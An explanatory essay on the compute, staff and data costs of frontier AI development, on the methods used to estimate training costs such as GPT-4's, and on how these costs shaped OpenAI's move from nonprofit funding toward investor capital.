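# What frontier AI development costs in computing and talent, and how those costs shape the way developers are funded

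## What has to be paid for, and how cost became an argument about structure

A frontier AI developer is an organisation that builds models at or near the highest general capability anyone has reached at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. To build such models and run them for users, a developer needs specialised chips in very large numbers, electricity and buildings for the chips, and researchers whom its rivals would also like to hire. The cost has climbed quickly. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in the whole of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, by the count in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a data collection from a research group that follows the industry. (Compute is the processing work that AI chips do. People measure it in arithmetic operations, in hours of chip time or, as here, in money.)

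Sums like these usually come from investors, who expect a return and often a say in how the company is run. Yet several developers describe their purpose as public, and OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with donors and no shareholders. It opened itself to investors in 2019, reasoning that frontier AI costs more than donors will give, so a developer with a public mission must take investors' money. This reasoning, known here as the capital argument, has since spread and underlies a series of unusual corporate structures. Whether it is right depends partly on which of several very different sums people mean by "the cost".

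### What the money buys

AI chips are processors that do enormous numbers of simple calculations at once. Nvidia designs the most widely used ones, Google and Amazon design their own, and a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes nearly all of them. Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, the H100, cost about $34,000, six times as much as its 2016 predecessor, but did seventeen times as much computation per dollar, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Computation has become cheaper, but bills have risen because developers buy much more of it. A frontier project uses tens to hundreds of thousands of chips. The chips also become outdated quickly. Since about 2017, the last frontier model trained on a typical leading chip has come about four years after the chip's release.

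Many developers rent their compute. OpenAI owned almost none of what it used in 2024 and paid cloud companies for it, according to Epoch AI. Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* (2026) explains that such customers sign contracts for reserved chip capacity, networking and storage, but do not buy the data centre. Laboratories inside larger technology companies, such as Google DeepMind, typically get an allotment from the parent company. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses this distinction to work out how much compute each developer has.

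A data centre with one gigawatt of power for its computing equipment costs about $38 billion before it opens. Epoch AI's model of a typical American facility of that size spreads the construction cost over the useful life of the equipment and puts the yearly cost at roughly $8.5 billion, of which electricity is about $0.6 billion on the model's assumptions about price and load. Server life affects the total far more than electricity does, and the yearly cost rises to $13 billion if the servers last three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. Nobody yet knows how long the current generation will last, so any figure for the yearly cost of owned compute depends on a guess about server life.

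*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) put research staff at 29–49% of the cost of developing the models it examined in depth, and energy at only 2–6%. Excluding equity, which made up a good part of staff pay, the range for staff drops to 19–33%. A nonprofit can rent chips with donated money but has no equity to offer researchers and engineers, so the need for talent affects a developer's structure in a way that the need for chips does not.

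Some training data comes free from the public web. Developers license more from publishers and pay specialists to write or grade examples. They also generate synthetic data with existing models, which counts as a compute cost.

The last cost is inference compute, which runs the finished models for users. Customers usually pay for it as they use it. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, when its revenue was $4.5 billion, and another $4.1 billion on compute for research and training. Research spending comes before there is a product to sell, so it is where a young developer most needs outside funding.

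### Four sums that people confuse

Take an invented developer, Tern, which rents its chips at $2 an hour each. Last year it released one model.

| Quantity | What it covers | Tern's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | The single run that produced the released model: 25,000 chips for 2,000 hours, or twelve weeks | $100 million |
| A year's research compute | That run, plus experiments, synthetic data and models Tern never released | $1 billion |
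| Total yearly spending | Research compute, plus $600 million for inference and $900 million for staff and everything else | $2.5 billion |
| Compute commitments | A five-year contract for future capacity at $2 billion a year | $10 billion |

One newspaper could report that Tern's model cost $100 million and another that Tern is spending $10 billion on AI, and both could cite a real document. The cost of the final training run is part of research compute, which is part of total spending. Commitments cover several future years, and each year's share will appear again in that year's spending, so adding them to the other three figures counts the same dollars twice.

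Even the smallest of the four depends on an accounting convention. If Tern had bought its 25,000 chips at $34,000 each, it would have paid $850 million upfront. But the run uses only 2,000 of the roughly 35,000 hours in a chip's four-year life, so its amortised cost, the share of the purchase price assigned to this run, is about $49 million before electricity and networking. The same run therefore costs $850 million, $100 million or $49 million, depending on whether we count the full purchase price, the rental price or the amortised cost. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* found a similar gap for real models, with estimates based on cloud prices about twice as large on average as those based on amortised cost.

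The proportions in the table are also plausible. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, roughly a tenth of it on the final runs of released models. They found shares of 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers. The OpenAI figure is less certain than it looks because it relies on documents that investors saw in September 2024, when the last quarter was still a projection, and on a guess that "multiple years" in those documents meant two. Still, the error would have to be very large for final runs to have accounted for most of the spending.

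OpenAI spent about $34 billion in total in 2025, according to audited figures that the Financial Times obtained and The Energy Mag's *OpenAI's Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) repeated. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion...* (2026) puts OpenAI's signed compute contracts at $730.4 billion, but AIStockWire is a small tracker that counts contracts at face value, including upper limits OpenAI may never reach. The 2026 contract total is well over a thousand times the cost of a final training run in 2024, though some of that difference is growth between the two dates.

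Commitments need the most careful reading because some are much firmer than others. Anthropic's amended share prospectus of November 2026 lists $895.4 billion in commitments, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Only $69.8 billion of that is due within twelve months, and about $213.8 billion belongs to arrangements that Anthropic can end or that depend on conditions, according to *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), a note by the investment firm AdValorem. OpenAI's spending plans are even less firm, since they are not debts and the company can revise them. In February 2026 it gave investors a target of about $600 billion for compute to 2030, and a July presentation lists $856 billion for compute and infrastructure. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) points out that the two categories may not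 match.

Which of these sums people quote can determine who they think could fund frontier development. The cost of the final training run makes it look affordable for a large foundation, while spending commitments make it look as if it needs the world's capital markets. The useful figure for working out who must fund a developer is total yearly spending minus revenue, together with whatever the developer must promise in advance to get any computing capacity.

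### The forms a developer can take

A nonprofit has no owners. Its board controls it and must pursue the stated purpose. It may sell products and pay good salaries, but nobody can take the surplus as profit, so it has no shares to sell and gets its money from gifts, grants, earnings and loans.

OpenAI created a capped-profit company in 2019 to raise capital while keeping a nonprofit in control. Investors could earn up to a set multiple of what they put in, and any returns beyond that belonged to the nonprofit.

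A public benefit corporation (PBC) does not cap profits. Shareholders normally elect the directors, who must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders above a minimum stake can sue to enforce that duty. A PBC can add other controls. For example, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust whose members have no financial stake and can generally elect a majority of the board.

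A subsidiary such as Google DeepMind belongs to another company, which appoints its managers, pays its bills and keeps its profits. Any promises of independence it has come from that owner.

Listed companies sell shares to the public on a stock exchange and must publish their accounts. Shareholders elect the board, with votes roughly in proportion to their shares unless founders hold special stock with extra votes. Companies with other legal forms can also list. Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, applied in October 2026 to list on Nasdaq.

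Finally, a government can pay for a model through a ministry, a national laboratory or a university. Officials or academics control such a public project, no shareholders profit from it, and its budget lasts as long as the government renews it.

### The capital argument in five steps

Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. The mission requires the developer to be at or near the frontier.
2. Staying there costs a certain sum.
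3. Donors and governments will not supply that sum.
4. Investors will, on certain terms.
5. The mission survives those terms.

The conclusion depends on all five steps, and people who dispute it often reject different ones. Even if every step is true, the argument doesn't establish which legal form a developer should use. Capped profits, benefit corporations and trusts are competing proposals for the terms in step 4, each meant to make step 5 true.

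Step 1 depends on the mission. A developer that wants to study the dangers of the most capable systems has some reason to need them. The case for building them itself is stronger if its place at the frontier has let it change something that outsiders could not, such as a rival's safety practice or a law. The case is weaker if outside researchers do comparable work on other companies' models or on open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download), or if another competitor mainly speeds up the race. A developer whose mission is to spread the benefits of AI widely might not need to be at the frontier at all.

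The evidence for step 2 is mixed. The cost of leading is rising. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputers had grown 1.9-fold a year, reaching an estimated $7 billion for xAI's Colossus in March 2025. On that trend, the leading machine of June 2030 would cost $200 billion. Following may be much cheaper, since most research compute goes on finding out what works, and a follower can learn that from the leader. If so, we would expect followers to use a larger share of their research compute for final runs. Denain and Wu found this pattern at MiniMax but not at Z.ai, and with only three companies to compare, they draw no firm conclusion. Clever methods can also replace some compute, although Epoch AI notes that testing whether they still work at scale often takes a lot of it. The cost to a developer therefore depends heavily on what "near"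 means in step 1, and in particular on whether it can do its work six months behind the leader.

Step 3 is a claim about people's willingness to give, so the best evidence is what happened when developers asked for public or charitable money on the necessary scale. A developer's failure to raise it supports the step, but very little can be concluded if the developer never seriously asked. A publicly funded model at the frontier would refute the step. The answer may also depend on the date, since foundations and science agencies have paid $100 million for single projects, but $10 billion a quarter is on the scale of a national programme.

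The easiest part to confirm is that investors will pay. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment: $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from SoftBank and Nvidia. Two of the three also sell computing to OpenAI, which makes the terms harder to interpret than the share price suggests. Lenders are providing money too. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes $34.5 billion of debt to buy Google chips for Anthropic to lease, $30 billion of it backed by Broadcom, a supplier that gains from the deal. The largest backed portion pays 5.75% interest and the unbacked portion pays 8.5%. Part of the difference is because the backed lenders are repaid first, and the rest compensates the other lenders for doubt about Anthropic. Step 4 would fail if a developer could raise the money only by giving up the controls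 that protect its mission, and the total raised does not rule that out.

Step 5 is the hardest to test, because a mission statement can stay the same while the organisation changes. Better evidence comes from decisions in which the mission conflicted with investors' returns, such as whether the developer held back a profitable product, whether people without a financial stake could remove the managers and ever tried to, and whether the limits that early investors accepted survived the next round of fundraising. The language of a prospectus is weaker evidence, though it counts for something. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close and often critical reading, concludes that Anthropic plays down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, but a company selling shares has good reason to do that whatever it intends.

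Compute commitments also affect step 5. AIStockWire classifies $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable, with exceptions such as a supplier's material breach. Under contracts like these, a developer that decided its mission required it to slow down would still owe most of the money and would have less to sell to cover it.

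## GPT-4 and the estimates of cost made from outside

When OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not publish how many chips it had used for training or what it had paid for them. Outsiders who estimate the cost take their inputs mostly from a leak. Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, described the training run to paying subscribers of SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry, and others soon copied the details onto the open web. One copy, *GPT-4 Tokens*, lists about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days at 32–36% of their theoretical maximum speed, for a total of 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers). OpenAI has not confirmed any of these details.

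*The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, by Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI and Stanford University, describes a method for estimating training costs from figures like these.

### From chip-hours to $40 million

To get the amortised cost of a run, the paper counts the value that the chips lost during it. Chips lose value mainly because better ones come onto the market. The paper takes the rate from the long-run improvement in computation per dollar, 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which means that a chip loses about 28% of its value each year. The calculation needs two formulas:

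> Value of a chip when training starts = purchase price × 10^(−0.14 × years since the chip became available)
>
> Hardware cost of the run = value of a chip when training starts × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour, and a year has 8,760 hours. The last factor, 0.14 × ln 10, comes to 0.322, which is the yearly rate at which the chips are losing value when the run begins.

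The paper multiplies the chip price by 1.66 to include the rest of the server, because Nvidia's complete eight-chip server cost that many times as much as eight separate A100s. It then adds 23% for the network that connects the servers. It calculates the cost of electricity separately, multiplying the server's rated power by 75% because servers rarely draw the maximum, by 1.1 for cooling and power losses, and by the industrial price of electricity.

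With the leaked chip count and the middle of the leaked range for the run's length, GPT-4 comes out like this:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 25,000 chips × 95 days × 24 hours | 57 million |
| Purchase price per chip, installed | $15,000 × 1.66 × 1.23 | $30,600 |
| Value when training began | 21 months of depreciation: $30,600 × 0.57 | $17,400 |
| Hardware cost | $17,400 × (57 million ÷ 8,760) × 0.322 | $36.5 million |
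| Electricity | 57 million hours × 0.67 kW × $0.08 | $3.1 million |
| Total | | $39.6 million |

The power figure is based on the 812.5 watts per A100 that Epoch AI uses for a standard server, and the electricity price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour is roughly what American industry paid in 2023. The total agrees with the paper's estimate of $40 million. By that estimate, GPT-4's training run was the most expensive that anyone had publicly announced.

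Outsiders often know how much computation a training run took but not how many chips it used. They can then estimate the chip-hours by dividing the FLOP by the chip's actual speed. An A100 can theoretically do 312 trillion operations a second, and at 34% of that speed GPT-4's 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP would take about 56 million chip-hours. The table gives 57 million, but the match isn't independent confirmation, because whoever compiled the leak may have calculated one number from the others.

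### Renting the chips, or buying them

The other common method multiplies chip-hours by a rental price. It is simpler and gives estimates about twice as high on average, but the result for any one model depends heavily on the price used. The leaked estimate uses $1 per chip-hour and comes to $63 million, a figure that the investment platform Longport (2023) reported within a day of the original article. (That total is slightly too high for the leak's own inputs, since even 25,000 chips running for 100 days would make only 60 million chip-hours.) *On the workflow, opportunities and challenges of developing foundation model in geophysics* (2025) lists $224 million for the same 57 million chip-hours, or $3.93 each. Cottier and colleagues asked cloud companies for quotes and found that large customers can pay well below the advertised price, so they use the rate for a three-year commitment, even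 for runs that lasted a few months.

The paper estimates that buying the cluster would have cost $800 million, twenty times the amortised cost. The 25,000 chips in the table come to $766 million installed. Microsoft, which owned the data centres and rented them to OpenAI, had to find that money before training could start.

*Report on Frontier Model Training*, an analysis of the same run, argues that the purchase price is the right measure even for a developer that rents. Low rental rates require commitments of several years, which cover most of a chip's useful life, so renting at those rates is similar to buying. A customer who reserved 25,000 chips for three years at $1 an hour each would owe $657 million, most of the purchase price, however short the training run was. The analysis puts GPT-4's cost at about $500 million. Most of the gap between that and $800 million comes from different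 assumptions about the equipment around the chips. The analysis takes it to be 30% of the hardware cost, while Cottier and colleagues' two multipliers imply about half.

I find the mortgage comparison persuasive for a developer that keeps training new models, but less so for one that needs a cluster only once and can find an owner willing to rent it out for three months.

The difference matters a great deal to a charity. In 2022, $40 million would have been a large grant, but it would have paid for training GPT-4 only if somebody else had already bought the cluster.

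OpenAI's 2022 budget was much closer to the purchase price than to the amortised cost. *Report on Frontier Model Training* quotes leaked projections for that year of $416 million for computing and data, $89 million for staff and $39 million for everything else.

### The share that goes to staff

Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full cost of developing GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B, including experiments and the pay of researchers and engineers. Hardware accounted for 47–64% of the total, and staff pay, including equity, for 29–49%.

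The paper estimates staff costs from the list of contributors to each model. It assumes that a typical contributor spent 20% of a full-time job on the project (plausibly 5% to 80%) and cost $330,000 a year ($210,000 to $690,000). GPT-3 had 25 contributors and GPT-4 had 284, but hardware costs over the whole of development also rose, from $4 million to $90 million, so the staff share of the total hardly changed. Gemini Ultra has the highest staff share, partly because Google listed 941 contributors, many of whom may have done very little, and partly because Google gets its own chips cheaply.

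The shares also depend on a guess about how much compute goes to experiments. The paper assumes that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run, with a median of 2.2. If the true multiple were 5 or 6, a staff share of 40% would fall to about 20%. In OpenAI's projected budget for 2022, staff made up 18% of the combined bill for staff, computing and data, which also suggests a lower share. Newer figures haven't settled the question, because Epoch AI could not separate staff from other spending in its breakdown of Anthropic's costs for 2025.

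### The forecast of billion-dollar runs

The amortised cost of the final training run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9) across 41 models that were among the ten largest of their time. Estimates based on rental prices grew at nearly the same rate, 2.5 times a year, which is reassuring because the two methods give very different costs for individual models. Starting from GPT-4's $40 million, the paper forecast that the most expensive publicly announced run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

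Others expected it sooner. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted training runs of about $1 billion in 2024 and closer to $10 billion for the following generation, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Patel and Wong wrote in 2023 that several companies would train models on supercomputers worth over $100 billion within "the next few years".

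The forecast for 2027 has less than a month left, and publicly known costs are below it. Poleg finds in *The price of the frontier* that the cost of the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database had risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 as of July 2026. That would be about $400 million, whereas growth of 2.4 times a year would have brought it to some $740 million by then. The largest run Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4, released by xAI in July 2025, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 23 times as much as GPT-4. A tenfold rise in cost by July 2025 would have been slightly ahead of the forecast, so the shortfall may only mean that developers have since kept their larger runs secret.

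Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training costs are growing by a factor of 3.5 a year, faster than the 2024 paper estimated. This is roughly consistent with Epoch AI's other figures. Training compute has grown 5 times a year since 2020 and computation per dollar has recently improved 1.49 times a year, which together imply that costs grow about 3.4 times a year. At 3.5 times a year from GPT-4's $40 million, training runs would have reached $1 billion in late 2025, though nobody outside the companies can say whether they did.

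Amodei's figure for 2024 looks high but not absurd. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained that year, Epoch AI assumes 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a training run of 90 to 165 days and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of about $390 million, and the high end of all three gives $1.2 billion.

After that, final training runs stopped following the trend, at least at OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* treats GPT-5 as an exception to a pattern in which each numbered generation had used around 100 times as much training compute as the one before. OpenAI's total spending on compute still more than doubled in the same period.

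### Most of the compute goes elsewhere

Final runs can shrink while spending grows because they use only a small part of a developer's compute. Epoch AI's estimate that they took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 starts from press reports of $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research. OpenAI had spread the research cost over several years, so Epoch AI doubled it, for a total of about $5 billion. It put the cost of the final runs of released models at about $500 million, most of it for GPT-4.5. The doubling is a guess, but it changes the result little. The share of final runs would be 12% without it and 8% if the research cost were tripled.

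No outsider knows how OpenAI divided the remaining $4.5 billion between experiments, synthetic data and models that it never released.

Developers that publish their own records show a similar pattern. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the computing used to develop Olmo 3, a family of open models from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. The project used 8.34 million chip-hours, of which 1.49 million went to the final runs. The other 82% went to failed runs, comparisons between methods and searches for good settings. The total excludes 4.9 million chip-hours that the team used to generate training data on a different type of chip.

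This is a measurement, so it avoids most of the guesswork in the OpenAI estimate, though Olmo 3 is a much smaller project. It may also explain why the 2024 paper's multiple of 2.2 now looks too low. Development took about half of the compute in an earlier Olmo project, which concentrated on the initial training on large amounts of text. Olmo 3 went through several later stages, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers, and every stage needed its own experiments. Development took 68.5% of the compute in the initial stage and over 90% in each later stage.

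*Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) made the same kind of count for Moshi, a speech model. The final run's share ranged from 0.9% to 15.5%, depending on the component and training stage. It was much higher for Moshi's language model, the most standard component, than for the rest. This fits the idea that following established methods costs much less than developing new ones.

### What the five largest developers use

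Final training runs are a poor guide to a developer's needs, so Epoch AI has begun to estimate all the compute each developer uses for research, training and inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) expresses the totals as the number of H100 chips that could in theory do the same number of operations per second.

| Developer | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval |
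|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

By the same measure, the 25,000 A100s used to train GPT-4 are equivalent to about 8,000 H100s. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was about 220 times as large as the cluster that trained GPT-4, its best model three years earlier, and 17 times as large as its fleet at the end of 2023. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users.

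The OpenAI figure is the most reliable of the large ones, because the company disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from that power and the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time. As a check, it also made an estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud bills of $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. The two estimates are close for the end of 2025 (1.74 million and 1.64 million) but differ by about a third for the end of 2024.

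Anthropic's figure rests partly on a memo that OpenAI, its main competitor, wrote for its own investors. In the memo, OpenAI put Anthropic's computing capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of its own, yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips, a large amount of capacity added late in the year, or an error in either number could explain the difference. For Google DeepMind and Meta, the main unknown is how much of the parent company's hardware the AI laboratory uses. Google rents many of its chips to other companies, and Meta uses many of its own to choose which advertisements and posts to show people.

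Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). By the third quarter of that year, Anthropic was spending at a rate of close to $40 billion a year. Either annual sum is about a thousand times the amortised cost of training GPT-4.

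### How far off the estimates could be

Cottier and colleagues give a 90% interval of 0.3 to 4 times their estimate of the amortised cost of a model trained on Nvidia chips. For GPT-4, the interval is $12 million to $160 million. Estimates of a cluster's purchase price require fewer assumptions and are usually accurate to within a factor of two.

The number of chip-hours is one of the largest sources of error, and for GPT-4 it depends on the leak. Dozens of articles repeat the leaked figures, which can make them look better supported than they are. Without a leak, outsiders calculate chip-hours from the size of the run and the utilisation, the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that the developer achieved. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large runs and uses a value from similar models if the developer hasn't published one. A run of GPT-4's size would take 38 million chip-hours at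 50% utilisation and 64 million at 30%.

Chip prices are the other large source of uncertainty. Google doesn't sell the chips it trains on, so the paper estimated that one generation of them cost $2,203 each to make and that a comparable chip would sell for $12,119, then used a figure between the two. The $30 million estimate for Gemini Ultra depends on that figure. The depreciation rate has a limited effect because a higher rate makes the chips worth less when training begins but also makes them lose value faster during the run, and the two effects partly cancel.

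Very few developers have published both their inputs and their costs, so outside estimates can rarely be checked. Meta's log puts the cost of OPT-175B at about $1.98 million, while the amortised method gives $0.7 million and the rental method $1.5 million. For BLOOM, an open model from a large research collaboration, the budget implies about $1.2 million for the final run, against $0.8 million amortised and $2 million rented. The amortised estimate was too low both times. Part of the gap reflects differences in what was counted, since Meta's log used an hourly rate, but it still suggests that $40 million is a low figure for GPT-4.

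None of these estimates include models that a developer trained but never released. The cost of those models appears only in yearly spending totals, which have become easier to check now that developers have begun publishing accounts to list their shares.

### Whether the money had to be spent

Better data would narrow all of these ranges, but it would not show that a developer needed to spend what it did, because the method estimates the cost of the run that took place, not of the cheapest run that would have produced an equally good model. GPT-4's run clearly involved some waste. *GPT-4 Tokens* attributes part of the low utilisation to failures that forced OpenAI to restart from saved copies of the model. At 50% utilisation, the same computation would have cost about a third less.

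Waiting would have saved more, since the leak estimated that a developer could have repeated the initial training in mid-2023 for roughly $21 million instead of $63 million, using about 8,000 H100s for 55 days. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 a single Microsoft data centre in Atlanta could do 23 runs of GPT-4's size every month. The higher price was for having the model in 2022, and whether a developer has to pay it depends on whether its mission requires it to be first.

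Research spending is harder to judge. Some of the $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent outside its final runs in 2024 must have gone on ideas that failed, and nobody could have known in advance which ones would. But a developer with more money can also afford experiments that a poorer one would skip or replace with a smaller test. Spending therefore reflects how much investors were willing to provide as well as how much the work required, and a rising trend in costs isn't enough to separate the two. Comparisons with developers that came close to the frontier on smaller budgets, such as DeepSeek in China, are better evidence of what the work required.

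Investors' money can also raise the price of compute for everyone. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of AI chips had risen by about 30% that year, and thought demand from Anthropic and OpenAI was the most likely cause. A developer funded by donations would also have had to pay the higher price.

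## OpenAI from 2015 to 2019: from donations to capped profits

In the summer of 2017 OpenAI was a nonprofit with 55 staff and about 600 AI chips, and its founders had begun to think that donations could not pay for what they wanted to build. Most of the evidence about their reasoning came out through a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder and the main early donor, filed against OpenAI and two of its other founders in 2024. OpenAI responded by publishing a first batch of old emails in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024) and a larger one nine months later in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024). *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* combines both with the court exhibits. The two sides chose what to release, so there may be gaps, but the emails were written years before the lawsuit, which makes them better evidence than what the same people later told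 a jury.

### A billion dollars announced, $135 million received

Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, proposed the laboratory to Musk in May 2015. He thought someone would inevitably build advanced AI, and that it would be better if Google did not build it first. Under his proposal, the technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, but staff would get "startup-like compensation" if the project worked. Musk had doubts about this structure, and in November he suggested an ordinary company alongside a nonprofit.

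Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them this would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He proposed announcing $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors did not give. By OpenAI's count, the nonprofit received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, or about $135 million in all. AP puts Musk's gifts at about $38 million, made between December 2015 and May 2017. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, he also paid the rent on OpenAI's office until 2020, which may explain the difference.

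Some of OpenAI's support came as discounted computing. In September 2016, Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million if it would promote Microsoft's products. The $50 million discount was more than Musk gave OpenAI in total. Musk wrote that the terms made him feel nauseous. Microsoft dropped the promotion requirement and agreed that either side could end the deal at any time.

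The nonprofit had no shares of its own to offer, so it competed for researchers with equity in its founders' other ventures. New recruits in early 2016 got a salary of $175,000 and a yearly bonus of $125,000, which they could take as stock in Y Combinator or in SpaceX, Musk's rocket company.

### The plan of July 2017

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained in June 2017 why the organisation suddenly needed more chips. Previously, a large cluster had let a laboratory run more experiments at once but not bigger ones, so a university could still compete with Google. By then, researchers had learned to make hundreds of GPUs (the graphics processors that serve as AI chips) work together on one experiment. Sutskever thought this had made the smallest competitive cluster 10 to 100 times larger, and he credited 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly.

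A month later Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman a plan under the subject line "The business of building AGI". OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Sutskever wanted to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost at most $12 million for the hardware and $5–6 million to run it for a year. Staff would grow from 55 to 80 by January 2018, 120 by January 2019 and 200 by January 2020. OpenAI would also seek exclusive use of a new chip from the start-up Cerebras, which he thought could put it far ahead of Google. Hardware spending would have to rise exponentially every year, but he saw reason to believe that AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware".

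The first year of this plan was cheap. Musk was then donating $5 million a quarter, which alone would have covered the new GPUs, but not the staff as well. The large costs came in the later years, and the founders' estimates of them rose quickly.

| Date | What the founders thought they needed |
|---|---|
| July 2017 | 5,000 GPUs for up to $18 million in the first year; 200 staff by January 2020 |
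| August 2017 | A data centre costing about $100 million; a first round of $200 million to $1 billion |
| January 2018 | Custom chips and a "massive" data centre within three years; 300 staff by the end of 2019 and 900 by the end of 2020 |
| December 2018 | Billions of dollars a year (Musk, who had left the board) |

Sutskever's $10 billion total depended on his forecast that AI hardware would become ten times faster every year for four or five years, a gain of at least 10,000-fold. Nvidia's leading chip became only about 100 times faster between 2016 and 2022, judging by Epoch AI's figures for price and performance. OpenAI had to make up the difference by buying more chips, and by 2026 it planned to spend five times his total on compute in a single year.

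OpenAI wrote in 2024 that by early 2017 "we all understood" the mission would take billions of dollars per year. In the founders' 2017 emails that OpenAI and the court have made public, the total for hardware is in the billions and the first fundraising round is at most $1 billion. The need for billions every year first appears in Musk's email of December 2018. An exponential path to $10 billion would have reached billions a year near its end, so the 2024 account isn't necessarily false, but it makes the need look more immediate than it did at the time.

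### The options they turned down

By July 2017 Musk, Brockman and Sutskever agreed that a nonprofit might no longer be the right form. Brockman sketched a plan for OpenAI to stay a nonprofit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit company making both AI and hardware in 2018, and become a government project at an unknown later date. On 11 August OpenAI's software beat top professionals at a one-on-one version of Dota 2, a complicated video game. Musk called the win the "triggering event" for the next step.

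The founders spent six weeks negotiating a company that Musk would lead. He wanted 50% to 60% of the equity, the post of chief executive, and the right to appoint four directors, while the other founders would appoint three. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that his share of the votes would fall to about a quarter as the board grew. His wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation for the new company on 15 September. Five days later, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk they could not accept a structure that might give one person absolute control over AGI, whatever his intentions at the time.

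In the same email they admitted that they had not objected to Musk's control sooner because the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their decisions. Brockman was blunter in his private notes that month, according to Fortune (2026). He wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" and worried that Musk's terms would "nuke" both the founders' ability to choose and "the economics".

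Musk replied within minutes that they could start something on their own or continue as a nonprofit, and that he would stop paying until they committed themselves. They continued as a nonprofit for a while. On 22 September, Shivon Zilis, who passed messages between Musk and the others, reported how much each founder thought donors would give. Brockman and Sutskever thought a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions of dollars. Altman saw a definite way to raise tens of millions but was unsure about more. He also said that Holden Karnofsky, a member of OpenAI's board, disliked the move to a for-profit and might give a larger sum if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Karnofsky had not committed to this, but Altman suggested a figure of $100 million.

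Nobody argued in these emails that the nonprofit had seriously tried to raise money and failed, but the founders kept looking for other sources. In January 2018 they considered an initial coin offering, a public sale of digital tokens that would serve as a way to buy computing in advance. OpenAI's safety staff worried about its effects, and Musk refused to support it because he thought it would destroy the organisation's credibility.

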